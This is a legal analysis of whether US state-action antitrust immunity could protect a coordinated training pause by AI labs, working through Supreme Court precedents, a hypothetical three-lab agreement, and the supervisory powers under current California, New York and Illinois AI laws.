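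The programme affected buyers far outside California, because the regulated zone produced almost all the raisins Americans ate, and between 90 and 95 per cent of the state's crop went to other states or abroad. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the growers would have violated the Sherman Act by setting up the same programme through private agreement. It upheld the programme anyway, because it found nothing in the Act's text or history to suggest that Congress wanted to restrain a state from carrying out its own policy. The Court also rejected a claim that the programme unconstitutionally interfered with interstate commerce.

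The growers had considerable influence over the programme. Ten of them could petition to start it, growers nominated most of the committee that ran it, and 65 per cent of producers had to consent before it could begin. But a state commission held the hearings, could modify the plan and had to approve it, and selling raisins without permission was a crime. The Court therefore treated the restraint as the state's own.

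The U.S. Supreme Court also warned that a state cannot shield private violations of the Sherman Act just by permitting them or calling them legal. A California statute that merely declared all AI safety agreements lawful would therefore not protect the labs.

### Who is acting

The more directly a restraint comes from the state, the less a defendant has to prove.

| Who is responsible for the restraint | Must show a clear state policy | Must show active state supervision |
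|---|---|---|
| State legislature, or state supreme court making rules | No | No |
| State agency | Usually | Probably not |
| City or county | Yes | No |
| State board controlled by active market participants | Yes | Yes |
| Private companies | Yes | Yes |

A legislature's own act is the state's policy, so immunity requires no further proof. A state supreme court has the same status when it makes rules, such as those for lawyers. In *Hoover v. Ronwin* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether a governor does too. A governor who wanted to protect a pause would therefore be safer asking the legislature for a statute than issuing an order.

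Cities are not sovereign, so to claim immunity they must show that the state authorised what they did. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Town of Hallie et al. v. City of Eau Claire* (1985), a Wisconsin city refused to treat sewage from neighbouring areas unless their residents voted to join the city. The neighbouring towns wanted to compete in collecting the sewage, but the city owned the only treatment plant available to them. The Court found the city immune because state law let the city decide which areas to serve. The Court did not require state supervision because it presumed that a city acts in the public interest, whereas a private company acts mainly for itself. City officials also face elections and more public scrutiny than company executives do.

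The U.S. Supreme Court noted that private companies regulating under a city's authority still need active state supervision, even though the city itself does not. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore could not protect a coordinated pause simply by supervising it.

A state agency controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates must meet the same two conditions for antitrust immunity as a private company. The Supreme Court established this in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Practising dentists held most of the board's seats, and the board told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, which many dentists sold at higher prices. A state AI safety board controlled by lab executives would also have to meet both conditions.

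The two conditions come from *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), in which California let wine producers dictate resale prices that no official reviewed. The restraint must be "one clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed as state policy", and the state itself must actively supervise it. California had stated its policy clearly enough, but the wine-pricing system did not qualify for immunity because the state did not actively supervise it.

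### Permission without compulsion

State-action immunity does not require a state to order companies to restrain competition. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference, Inc. v. United States* (1985), which concerned trucking rates set by public commissions in North Carolina, Georgia, Tennessee and Mississippi. Trucking companies could propose rates jointly through associations called rate bureaus, but each remained free to file its own proposal. The Justice Department sued the bureaus for price fixing, and the lower courts ruled against the bureaus because no state had compelled the companies to act together.

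The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. It said the states had good reasons to leave the choice to the companies. Joint proposals saved money and gave the commissions fewer filings to examine, and a company that thought the joint rate too high could propose a lower one to win customers. The Court also reasoned that protecting only compulsory restraints would encourage states to compel more of them. The Justice Department conceded that the commissions supervised the rates, so the bureaus won.

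Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the states merely tolerated price fixing. In his view, federal law interferes with a state's programme only if the state requires what federal law forbids. Trucking companies did not face that conflict because they could file their own rates, and a lab would not face it if it could decline to join a pause. Under the majority's rule, however, a state could authorise labs to agree on a pause without requiring any of them to take part.

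The majority also refused to ask whether immunity was necessary to make the state's programme work. A state that wanted to protect a pause would therefore not have to prove in federal court that the labs could not have achieved the same safety by acting separately. *Professional Engineers* bars judges from deciding that safety justifies less competition, but a state legislature may make that decision, and federal judges will not review whether it was correct.

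### How specific the policy must be

Three of the four states in the trucking case had statutes that expressly permitted joint rate proposals. Mississippi's statute did not mention them and only required the state's commission to prescribe "just and reasonable" rates. The U.S. Supreme Court found this sufficient because the legislature had plainly intended a regulator, not the market, to set trucking rates. Legislatures create agencies to deal with details that legislators cannot foresee, and an agency could do little if it needed express authority for every step.

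Mississippi's commission had no power to choose free competition instead. This distinguished the case from *Community Communications v. Boulder* (1982), in which a Colorado city had stopped a cable television company from expanding. The state constitution gave the city broad powers of self-government, but these were neutral, since the city could equally have used them to encourage competition.

A state's policy on one market does not cover a neighbouring one. In *Cantor v. Detroit Edison* (1976), a Michigan electricity company supplied light bulbs without a separate charge, under a tariff that the state commission had approved. A bulb retailer sued. The company had no immunity because, although Michigan regulated the distribution of electricity, it had shown no intention of displacing competition in light bulbs. A state that regulates how AI labs protect users' data would likewise have no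 evident policy on how quickly they train new models.

*Hallie* seemed to make clear articulation fairly easy to prove. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a legislature need not mention competition if anticompetitive effects are a "foreseeable result" of the power it grants. Lower courts sometimes took this to cover almost any effect a legislature could have imagined.

In *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013), the Supreme Court corrected lower courts that had been too quick to find a clear state policy. Georgia let local governments create hospital authorities with the power to buy and lease hospitals. One authority, which owned one of the two hospitals in its county, decided to buy the other and lease it to a subsidiary of the private organisation that already managed the first. A federal appeals court granted immunity, reasoning that the legislature could have anticipated that hospital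 purchases would sometimes reduce competition.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Many organisations have the power to buy property and usually use it without creating a monopoly. The authority therefore had to show that less competition was the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the power Georgia had granted. The sewage statute in *Hallie* met this standard because a city that chooses whom to serve necessarily excludes someone. Georgia's statute did not, since a hospital authority could do its work without buying its only local competitor.

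The Ninth Circuit's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Seattle* (2018) matters particularly to the labs because the Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers California. A Seattle ordinance let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively with companies such as Uber over payments between the drivers and the companies. The drivers were independent contractors, and therefore separate businesses under antitrust law, so an agreement among them on those payments was price fixing. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* (2017) supported the business groups challenging the ordinance.

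Washington State's statutes let cities regulate taxis and similar services, including fares, and impose other requirements for safe and reliable service. They also declared that cities could do this without federal antitrust liability. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless denied Seattle immunity and revived the antitrust claims. It found that the statutes concerned passenger transport and set no clear policy on the fees that drivers paid to the companies for referring passengers. It also held that the state had not supervised the bargaining.

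The decision suggests that an existing safety statute may not provide authority for a pause. Seattle could argue that drivers' pay affects the safety of the service, just as labs could argue that the speed of development affects the safety of their models. Even if both arguments are right, a connection with safety does not establish a state policy of letting competitors agree on pay or speed.

### When the government imposes the restraint

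Immunity matters only if the conduct would otherwise violate antitrust law. When a government itself imposes a restraint, companies do not form an agreement by obeying it. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a city's rent control ordinance amounted to price fixing. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance without deciding whether the city had state-action immunity. The landlords charged similar controlled rents because the law capped them, and complying with that law did not amount to a conspiracy.

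Suppose a state forbids labs to train models above a certain size until a regulator has approved their safeguards. The labs may all stop on the same day without any agreement among them, which is why Felstead saw no antitrust violation in a pause required by law. The labs may also help get the law passed. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a city kept its immunity even though its officials had allegedly conspired with a local billboard company to restrict its competitor. This protection covers only what the government decided, so if the law requires a three-month delay and the labs privately agree on six, the additional three months are the labs' own restraint.

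Antitrust law can still override a state statute that gives private companies too much control. *Rice v. Norman Williams Co.* (1982) concerned a California statute that let importers bring in a brand of spirits only if the distiller had authorised them. The Supreme Court said that a state statute fails on its face only if it requires or authorises conduct that violates antitrust law in every case, or puts irresistible pressure on a company to violate it. The California statute survived because courts judge a distiller's restrictions on its own distributors under the rule of reason. A statute authorising competitors to fix prices would be much more vulnerable, since price fixing is illegal per se.

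Courts call some restraints hybrid because private parties choose the terms and the state enforces them. In *Schwegmann Brothers v. Calvert Distillers* (1951), a Louisiana statute let distillers that had signed minimum-price contracts with some retailers enforce those prices against retailers that had signed nothing. The Supreme Court did not allow it. A statute that made a pause negotiated by three labs binding on a fourth would create a similar problem, because the three labs would decide the terms and the state would only enforce them. The statute would need to satisfy both of *Midcal*'s conditions.

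A direct command is therefore legally simpler than a supervised agreement, and it binds labs that would never volunteer, but officials have to decide which training to stop and when it may resume. A supervised agreement lets the labs propose these technical terms, but it needs immunity because the proposal is a deal between competitors. The raisin programme combined the two methods. Growers helped design the restraint, and the state adopted and enforced it.

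### Drafting a clear policy

Two invented clauses show how much the wording matters. The first is a general mandate:

> The Department of Technology shall promote AI safety and may encourage developers to cooperate for that purpose.

The other addresses delays directly:

> Developers of covered models may agree to delay or suspend training of those models, subject to approval by the Department. The Legislature intends such agreements to displace competition over the pace of development.

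The general mandate would almost certainly not protect a pause. The department could promote safety by paying for research or organising shared evaluations while the labs went on competing. A pause is one conceivable form of cooperation, but after *Phoebe Putney* that is not enough. Mississippi's success with a general statute does not help, because its commission had to set trucking rates rather than leave them to the market. The department also could not fix this by issuing a regulation that permits pauses. The U.S. Supreme Court held in the trucking case that an agency acting alone cannot immunise private conduct, because the policy has to come from the state itself, normally through its legislature.

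The delay clause would meet the first condition because it specifies the conduct, as the statutes of North Carolina, Georgia and Tennessee did. It does not matter that labs may refuse to join. The sentence about displacing competition is useful evidence of intent, but the clause would probably meet the condition without it, since an agreement to delay training inevitably reduces competition over how soon new models appear. The approval requirement is a first step toward meeting the second condition, but the department would still have to review the agreements in practice.

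Even this clause covers only training. Labs that also agreed to hold back finished models would have to argue that the legislature meant to include releases, and the Seattle decision suggests they might lose. They could not plausibly argue that the clause covers an agreement to keep subscription prices steady during the pause. A legislature that wanted to protect a full coordinated pause would need to list training, internal use and release separately.

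## What counts as active supervision

Suppose a state passes the delay clause, and three labs ask its technology department to approve a six-month pause. The clause supplies the clear state policy that immunity requires. Immunity then depends on how the department supervises the agreement, and if a customer sues, the labs have to prove that it supervised enough. The Supreme Court's five leading decisions on this question all went against the party claiming immunity, so the law consists mainly of examples of too little supervision.

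### Enforcing terms that companies choose

*California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), in which the U.S. Supreme Court established the two conditions for immunity, concerned a law that required every wine producer and wholesaler to file a price contract or price schedule with the state. A wholesaler that sold to shops below the filed price risked a fine or the suspension of its licence. Midcal, a wholesaler, had sold 27 cases of Gallo wine for less than the filed price and went to court to stop the state from enforcing the law.

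California collected the price schedules and punished wholesalers that ignored them, but it did not set the prices, review whether they were reasonable, or monitor the market. The U.S. Supreme Court described this as a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing. By the same reasoning, a state that fined any lab for breaking a pause but never examined its terms would be enforcing a private agreement without supervising it.

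New York went a little further with the liquor law that the Court considered in *324 Liquor Corp. v. Duffy* (1987). Shops had to charge at least 112 per cent of the bottle price posted by their wholesaler. The legislature chose the 12 per cent markup, so the state set part of the price, but the wholesaler chose the posted price and could sell by the case for less. If it posted $10 a bottle, a shop that had paid only $8 still had to charge at least $11.20. If the wholesaler posted $15 and kept charging the shop $8, the minimum retail price rose to $16.80. According to the Court, the shop that brought the case had lost its licence for ten days and forfeited a $1,000 bond.

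New York's highest court had already found too little active supervision, as a Justice Department brief recounted, and the Supreme Court agreed. The Court suggested that a fixed markup on the price the shop actually paid might have been acceptable. A wholesaler could then raise the shop's minimum price only by charging the shop more. A legislature can therefore do some of the supervising in the statute, as long as private companies don't control the terms it leaves open. A law that limited every pause to six months would set the maximum length, but the labs would still decide which models to stop and when to restart them.

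### Power over the particular decision

Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, a city of about 10,000 people with one hospital. He turned down a partnership in the Astoria Clinic, whose doctors made up most of the hospital's staff, and opened a competing practice. The clinic's doctors stopped referring patients to him and sent some to surgeons 50 miles away. In 1981 a committee of the hospital's medical staff recommended ending his right to practise there because it judged his care substandard. A clinic partner chaired the panel that heard his defence, and its members refused to testify about their possible bias. Patrick resigned before the panel decided, and he sued the clinic's partners. The jury awarded him $650,000, which the judge tripled.

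A federal appeals court found substantial evidence that the doctors had acted in bad faith, but it granted them immunity. Oregon required hospitals to conduct such peer reviews, and several public bodies had some part in the process. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, after asking whether any of those bodies could overturn the result of a review:

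- The state Health Division could act against a hospital that had no review procedure, and could even revoke its licence. It had no power to reverse a decision about an individual doctor.
- The state medical board received a notice when a doctor lost hospital privileges, so that it could consider action on the doctor's licence. It could not restore the privileges.
- The state courts might not hear such cases at all. If they did, they would ask only whether the procedure had been reasonable and whether some evidence supported the decision.

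The Court held that state officials must "have and exercise power to review particular anticompetitive acts" and disapprove those that conflict with state policy. Oregon regulated hospitals and doctors extensively, but no official could disapprove the clinic doctors' decision about Patrick.

The doctors also argued that effective peer review protects patients and that fear of antitrust suits would discourage it. The Court replied that this was an argument for Congress. *Law and the Physician* (1993) points out that Congress had already responded with the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, which protects properly conducted peer review regardless of state action.

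### When silence is not approval

Many regulators can reject a proposal but seldom do. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992) concerned companies that insure buyers and lenders against defects in the ownership of land. The companies search public records before issuing a policy, and they had set uniform fees for these searches through associations called rating bureaus. The bureaus filed the fees with state insurance offices under a "negative option" system, in which the fees took effect unless the state rejected them within a set period, such as 30 days.

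In Wisconsin, officials approved a major filing in 1971 and asked for supporting evidence, which arrived in 1978. They approved an 11 per cent increase in 1981 after checking the data for accuracy, but nobody looked into the insurers' expenses. They gave another increase a cursory reading the next year and let it take effect. In Montana, officials told the bureau that its only major filing could take effect at once and that it should send more profit data later. An FTC judge found no evidence that the bureau ever sent the data.

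A federal appeals court had considered this sufficient because, under its test, a state supervised actively if its programme had staff, money, legal powers and some basic level of activity. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that the "mere potential for state supervision" cannot replace a decision by the state. State law may have treated silence as approval, but no official had decided that these should be the fees for a title search.

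The Court asked whether the details of the fees were the product of "deliberate state intervention" or simply of an agreement among the insurers. It did not require the regulation to be good. Labs may therefore be immune if an official studies the evidence and approves a foolish pause, but not if the official files away a sensible one without reviewing it. This follows from the purpose of the doctrine, which is to protect a state's right to make its own policy, including bad policy.

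Connecticut was a closer case. An official there carefully reviewed a 20 per cent increase and discussed it with the bureau, but testified that he had no authority to question some expense figures he thought quite high. The Supreme Court sent that part of the case back to the appeals court, which in 1993 denied immunity there too because the official, though diligent, lacked the necessary authority.

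Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in dissent that the rule makes a company's liability depend on the diligence of officials it doesn't control. Two companies could file identical fees under identical statutes in two states, and only one would owe treble damages, because its regulator was lax. She thought a company would be "foolhardy" to join such a programme voluntarily. She added that the more reasonable a proposal is, the less a regulator needs to change, so the regulator's influence is harder to prove. Justice Antonin Scalia, who voted with the majority, agreed that the rule would create uncertainty and that companies would abandon some state programmes. He accepted this partly because he doubted that the immunity should exist.

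These objections apply directly to AI labs, which can read a statute before joining a pause but can't know how carefully an official will read the agreement. The majority was more concerned that states would get an immunity they never wanted. Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states had asked the Court to keep the doctrine narrow, because they regulate many industries without intending to end competition in them.

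The Court did not question programmes in which officials check a sample of decisions or prescribe a rate of return, or in which supervision occasionally lapses. It added that states might not need any particular form of regulation for purposes other than uniform prices. Labs could cite this remark because a pause does not set prices, but it would probably not help them much. An output restriction also tends to raise prices, and the Court later required active supervision in a case that involved no agreement on prices.

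### The four requirements

*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a board run by practising dentists that drove cheaper teeth whiteners out of the market. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, most of the dentists who complained to the board were worried about low prices, and few mentioned harm to patients. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering recipients to stop, many of which warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It could instead have proposed a formal rule, which a commission appointed by the legislature would have had to approve, or asked a court for an injunction.

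In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court listed the few requirements that always apply. The supervisor has to review the substance of the restraint as well as the procedure that produced it. Companies can hold hearings and keep careful minutes and still choose whatever suits them, as the jury found the Astoria doctors had done, so an official who checks only the procedure will not learn whether the result serves the state's policy.

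The supervisor must also have the power to veto or modify the particular decision. Otherwise an official who disapproves can only complain, and the companies' decision stands. A general power to punish the companies is not enough. Oregon, for example, could close a hospital that had no peer review but could not reinstate a surgeon.

Under *Ticor*, the state has to make an actual decision. The Court connected this rule to political accountability. Voters know whom to blame when officials approve a restraint that costs customers money, but if officials do nothing, the companies benefit from the state's authority without anyone in government having taken responsibility for the restraint.

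Finally, the supervisor cannot be an active market participant, because it would then face the same temptation as the companies it oversees. The Court said that ethical standards can blend with private motives in ways that are hard to recognise even for the people who hold them, and it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. This description fits well for AI executives who sincerely fear their own technology and whose companies would also gain from a slower race.

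The dental board did not claim that anyone had supervised it, so the Court had no actual system to compare with the list. It said only that the inquiry is flexible and that officials need not become involved in daily operations or "micromanagement". The review must give "realistic assurance" that the restraint promotes state policy and not just the interests of the people who proposed it.

Three justices dissented. Justice Samuel Alito thought that a state agency was part of the state whoever sat on it, and pointed out that growers had a large part in the raisin programme the Court upheld in *Parker*. He also asked how many market participants it takes to control a board, and whether a dentist who stops practising during a short term on the board still counts as a market participant.

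### What the record should contain

FTC staff answered some of these questions in October 2015, in guidance for states that needed to reform their licensing boards (FTC 2015). Under the guidance, the supervisor should collect the facts it needs, such as by gathering data, holding public hearings, inviting comments and investigating market conditions. If the board has already done this work properly, the supervisor can use its materials. The supervisor should then assess the proposal's merits against the statute's standards and issue a written decision that approves, modifies or rejects it, with reasons. A court can later use that decision as evidence that the review took place.

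The staff also describe arrangements that would not count as active supervision. A state official who has one vote among several on a board does not supervise it, because the other members can outvote her. An attorney general who regularly advises a board does not supervise it either, unless he can overrule it. Even an independent agency with ample staff and veto power does not qualify if it approves whatever it receives after a cursory look.

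The staff answer Alito's questions strictly. Someone who suspends her practice to serve on a board, and intends to return to it, is still a market participant. Market participants can also control a board without a majority. In one example, a board has four lay members and three electricians, and new rules need five votes. The electricians can block any rule, so the state has to supervise the board. The staff might reach the same conclusion if rules needed only four votes but the lay members routinely deferred to the electricians.

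An AI board could easily run into both problems. A researcher on leave from a frontier lab would probably count as a participant, and lay members might defer to the lab employees on technical matters. The board would then be disqualified from supervising the labs. The same people could safely contribute their expertise if the board only advised an independent official who made the decisions.

The guidance has limited authority because it gives the views of the FTC's staff and does not bind the Commission. It also says that a state can depart from it without necessarily losing immunity. The staff think that legislatures should generally leave boards subject to antitrust law instead of arranging immunity for them. The guidance covers licensing boards, but its reasoning applies fairly well to private companies because the Supreme Court compared boards run by market participants to private trade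 associations. However, the same steps might produce a weaker review of a training pause, because a state official would depend heavily on technical information that only the labs have. An outsider can investigate the questions a dental board decides with moderate effort.

### How deep, and how soon

Nobody has established how thoroughly an official must examine a proposal. The official in *Ticor* who only checked the arithmetic did too little, but the Supreme Court does not require daily management, and most realistic reviews fall between the two. Under *Ticor*, the state must play "a substantial role in determining the specifics" of the policy. An official who studies a proposal and approves it unchanged should meet this standard, since the Court also accepts approval as a decision. But it would look suspicious if the official approved every proposal unchanged, and the labs would want a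 file showing that the official had considered alternatives.

States cannot always fix weak supervision by adding a formal approval step. In 2017 the FTC filed a complaint against a Louisiana board that regulated the fees paid to property appraisers. The governor then ordered additional reviews, and the board reissued its rule. The FTC still denied immunity in 2018, demanding that the state's overseers meaningfully review the merits.

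The timing requirement is less certain than the FTC's advice suggests. Its staff say that supervision must come before the restraint takes effect, which is the safer course, but the Supreme Court did not include this in its 2015 list of requirements. In *Patrick*, the Court objected that no official could overturn a peer review decision, which suggests that a prompt and complete review afterwards might have been enough. In *Ticor*, however, the Court counted it against the insurers that their fees stayed in force for seven years while Wisconsin waited for evidence. If labs stop training on Monday because of an emergency and the state approves the pause two weeks later, the approval may protect them from then on. A plaintiff could still claim damages for the first two weeks, and no Supreme Court decision clearly settles whether that claim would succeed.

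People can often challenge a board's decision in state court, but this may not count as active supervision, even if other kinds of later review can. Texas's medical board, which practising doctors dominated, in effect required a physical examination before a doctor could prescribe drugs. Teladoc, which offers consultations by video, sued under federal antitrust law. Texas argued that its courts supervised the board because they could strike down any arbitrary rule. A federal trial judge rejected this argument in 2015, and the board withdrew its appeal before a higher court could rule.

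Alexander Volokh argues in *Antitrust Immunity, State Administrative Law, and the Nature of the State* that the judge was right. Statutes are usually vague enough to permit several rules. A court that defers to a board asks only whether the board's choice is one the statute permits, and leaves the choice to the doctors. If a statute lets a board require an examination, a video call or neither, a deferential court could uphold all three, so it hasn't decided which one the state wants. Volokh thinks judicial review can count as active supervision only if the judge decides the merits afresh, which state courts rarely do.

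Volokh also distinguishes between a review that someone could request and one that has taken place. The right to sue is only potential supervision, is expensive to use, and often arises only after the harm is done. But if someone does sue and a state court upholds the restraint on its merits, he would grant immunity. He had previously written a brief on the Teladoc appeal for himself and 54 other scholars, but his position fits *Patrick* well, since the Oregon courts would have reviewed the clinic doctors' decision deferentially. A state could not make labs immune just by letting critics challenge their pause in court.

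Even labs with a strong claim to immunity might face years of litigation, including a trial, before they can establish it. SmileDirectClub, which sold teeth aligners, sued members of Georgia's dental board over a rule that required a dentist to be in the building when staff took digital scans of a customer's teeth. The governor had certified the rule, but a federal trial court let the case continue in 2019. Two years later the full Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, held that the board members could not appeal the denial of immunity until the case was over. Several other federal appeals courts also bar such early appeals.

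### The tobacco settlement

The 1998 tobacco settlement may be the closest precedent for a safety agreement that restrains output. Forty-six states had sued, or could have sued, the largest American cigarette manufacturers over the cost of treating smokers. The four largest companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising, particularly to young people. The states wanted fewer people to smoke, so the settlement was partly meant to reduce cigarette sales.

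Critics said the terms also protected the companies from competition. Payments were divided by market share, so a company had to pay more if it took customers from the others. Smaller manufacturers that joined early paid only on sales above their 1998 market share, or above 125 per cent of their 1997 share if that was higher. This discouraged them from growing. The states also agreed to pass laws requiring manufacturers that stayed out to put a comparable amount per cigarette into escrow, a reserve for future legal claims. The large companies could therefore raise prices with less fear that a rival would undercut them.

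Cigarette wholesalers sued the large manufacturers, calling their settlement with the states an output cartel. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Co. v. Philip Morris* (2001), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, agreed that the wholesalers had alleged an antitrust violation and denied the manufacturers state-action immunity. The states had negotiated and signed the settlement and continued to enforce many of its terms, including those on payments and advertising, but they had no authority over the manufacturers' prices or production, where the alleged harm to competition occurred.

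The manufacturers won anyway, under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects attempts to influence the government. The Third Circuit reasoned that negotiating and settling a dispute with sovereign states is a form of petitioning, and that the companies were not liable for the effects of the resulting agreement. The Ninth Circuit protected the manufacturers on similar grounds in *Sanders v. Brown* (2007).

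In New York, cigarette importers instead sued state officials and asked the court to strike down the laws that supported the settlement. In *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* (2004), the Second Circuit allowed the case to proceed. If the importers' allegations were true, New York's laws were helping private companies divide the market, and the state had not shown that it reviewed the resulting prices. The companies' right to petition for such laws did not make the laws valid. The court was considering only a complaint, so the importers still had to prove their allegations.

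After a trial, the Second Circuit ruled for New York in *Freedom Holdings v. Cuomo* (2010) because the cigarette importers had not proved that the state's tobacco laws conflicted with the Sherman Act. It found that the laws did not require or authorise conduct that was illegal per se, or put irresistible pressure on anyone to engage in it. Manufacturers could still set their own prices and sell as many cigarettes as they liked, as long as they made the required payments. New York's supervision of the industry did not decide the case.

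A coordinated pause would have more trouble with that defence. The tobacco settlement made additional sales more expensive, but a pause forbids specified training or releases outright, so the labs could not say that each remained free to produce as much as it wanted. The petitioning defence might be more useful. If several states sued the labs over dangerous models and settled in return for a joint pause, the labs could rely on *Bedell* and *Sanders*, provided there was a genuine dispute to settle.

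Critics could also object that *Bedell* lets companies avoid the supervision requirement by making the government a party to their agreement. In *Midcal*, California had passed and enforced a law, which is considerably more than signing an agreement, but the wine dealers still lost because no official had reviewed the prices. A court outside the Third and Ninth Circuits could reasonably ask why a settlement should protect companies when a statute did not.

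## How a state could supervise a pause agreed by AI labs

No court is known to have applied state-action immunity to an agreement between AI labs, so this section uses a hypothetical one. The example shows that immunity would depend heavily on the state office's supervision, which existing offices are far from able to provide.

### An invented agreement

Suppose three labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sign a contract to stop all their training runs above 10^26 computing operations for 90 days if any lab's model fails a named test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own. Their home state has passed the delay clause, which permits such agreements if a state office approves them, so the contract meets the first condition for immunity. On 1 March, Alder's newest model fails the test.

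In Version A, the labs file their plan with the office in January. The office has 30 days to object but never replies. All three labs stop on 1 March and resume on 30 May, and a subscriber sues because better models would have come out sooner without the pause.

In Version B, the labs give the office their test data and the logs of their computing use after the failure. The office also takes evidence from a smaller developer, several business customers and two university researchers. On 22 March it issues a written order that permits the pause, shortens it to 60 days and sets a review for 21 April.

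| Requirement for active supervision | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Officials review the substance of the restraint | Fails. Nobody asked whether 90 days or the compute limit made sense | Passes if the order deals with the evidence |
| Officials can veto or modify it | Probably passes, since the office could have objected | Passes |
| The state makes an actual decision | Fails. The office said nothing | Passes |
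| The supervisor is not an active market participant | Depends on who runs the office | Depends on who runs the office |

The labs in Version A would argue that the office knew about the plan and could have stopped it. The title insurers in *Ticor* made much the same argument about their fees and lost. If subscribers proved that the pause cost them $1 million a day, their damages over 90 days would be $90 million, which the court would triple to $270 million.

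Even a letter of approval in January might not have protected the labs from antitrust liability. *Patrick* requires officials to review particular anticompetitive acts, and in January nobody knew which model would fail or how badly. A careful legislature would require a new decision after each failed test. It would also reverse the default, so that a plan lapses if the office does not respond. Inaction would then end the labs' pause, but it would not expose them to a treble-damages suit over a pause they thought was lawful.

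### What a written order leaves open

The labs in Version B still have a problem during the three weeks before the order. Alder can stop training at once on its own. But if Birch and Cedar also stop on 1 March because the contract requires it, they restrain trade for 21 days without approval. On the same invented figures, the judgment would be $63 million if a court decides that the later approval does not cover those days. If they wait for the order, they may spend three weeks training models with the same flaw. A statute could reduce this risk by letting the office approve a pause of a few days based on the test report alone, with a full review to follow. A court might find so quick a review superficial, but an official would at least have read the report and decided to permit a pause of, say, five days.

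The office also depends on the labs for its facts, so it needs authority to question what they submit. Connecticut's official lacked that authority in *Ticor*, and the AI office would have a similar problem if Cedar could withhold its compute logs as trade secrets. The office should be able to demand records, have someone rerun the test, and refuse approval when data are missing.

The cut from 90 days to 60 is useful evidence that the state took part in the decision. The office's reasons are better evidence than the size of the cut, because labs that expect a cut can ask for more days than they want. For example, the order might explain that the labs need about 50 days to fix and retest their safeguards and that an outside check takes another 10, while the last 30 days would mostly delay unrelated products. A judge would ask only whether an official had made those estimates, not whether they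 were correct.

The order protects only the conduct it permits, so the labs have no immunity if they are still idle by agreement on day 61 or if they use their meetings about the pause to compare launch dates. Missing the review date is also a risk. Under *Ticor*, an occasional lapse is tolerable, but a plaintiff would compare a missed review with Wisconsin's seven-year wait for the insurers' evidence. The order could avoid this risk by expiring on 21 April unless the office renews it.

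### What state AI offices can do now

Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In September, California added two laws on AI auditors. Through these laws, the states learn a good deal about individual labs but gain little authority over agreements between labs.

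| Law | State body | What it receives | Its strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents | The attorney general can seek penalties for breaches |
| California SB 813, with criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Yearly reports from approved auditors about their methods | Ending an auditor's approval |
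| California AB 1405, with a registry due by January 2029 | Government Operations Agency | Auditors' details and complaints about them | Removing an auditor from the registry |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports, risk summaries and ownership details | The attorney general can seek penalties, including from a lab that breaks its own safety framework |
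| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Incident reports, risk summaries and audit reports | The attorney general can seek penalties |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the 2024 bill the governor vetoed. From 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. Ruling on a plan for the next 60 days would require quite different powers from reporting on past incidents.

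The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the most detailed of the frontier statutes. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same limit as in the invented agreement, and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Those developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but Alder's failed test would probably not count as one, because the definition mostly covers actual harm, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The office might first hear of the failure in a quarterly summary, after the pause had ended.

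From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and a late filer owes $1,000 a day. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the office cannot withhold permission on the ground that a model is dangerous.

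Labs could still try to fit a pause into the New York law, which penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework by up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If each lab wrote into its framework that it would stop training when another lab's model failed, the state could punish a lab that kept going. But no official would have reviewed the promise, so the labs would lose for the same reason as the wine dealers in *Midcal*. Publishing matching promises would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

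The act also lacks a clear policy of limiting competition. Its findings state that "collective safety" will depend partly on developers taking due care, and frameworks must explain how a lab incorporates "industry consensus best practices". A lab would cite both phrases as evidence of such a policy, but labs can take care individually and adopt common practices without agreeing to stop work, so the phrases would probably not be enough after *Phoebe Putney*. The act's duties also "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which presumably include a customer's right to sue under antitrust law.

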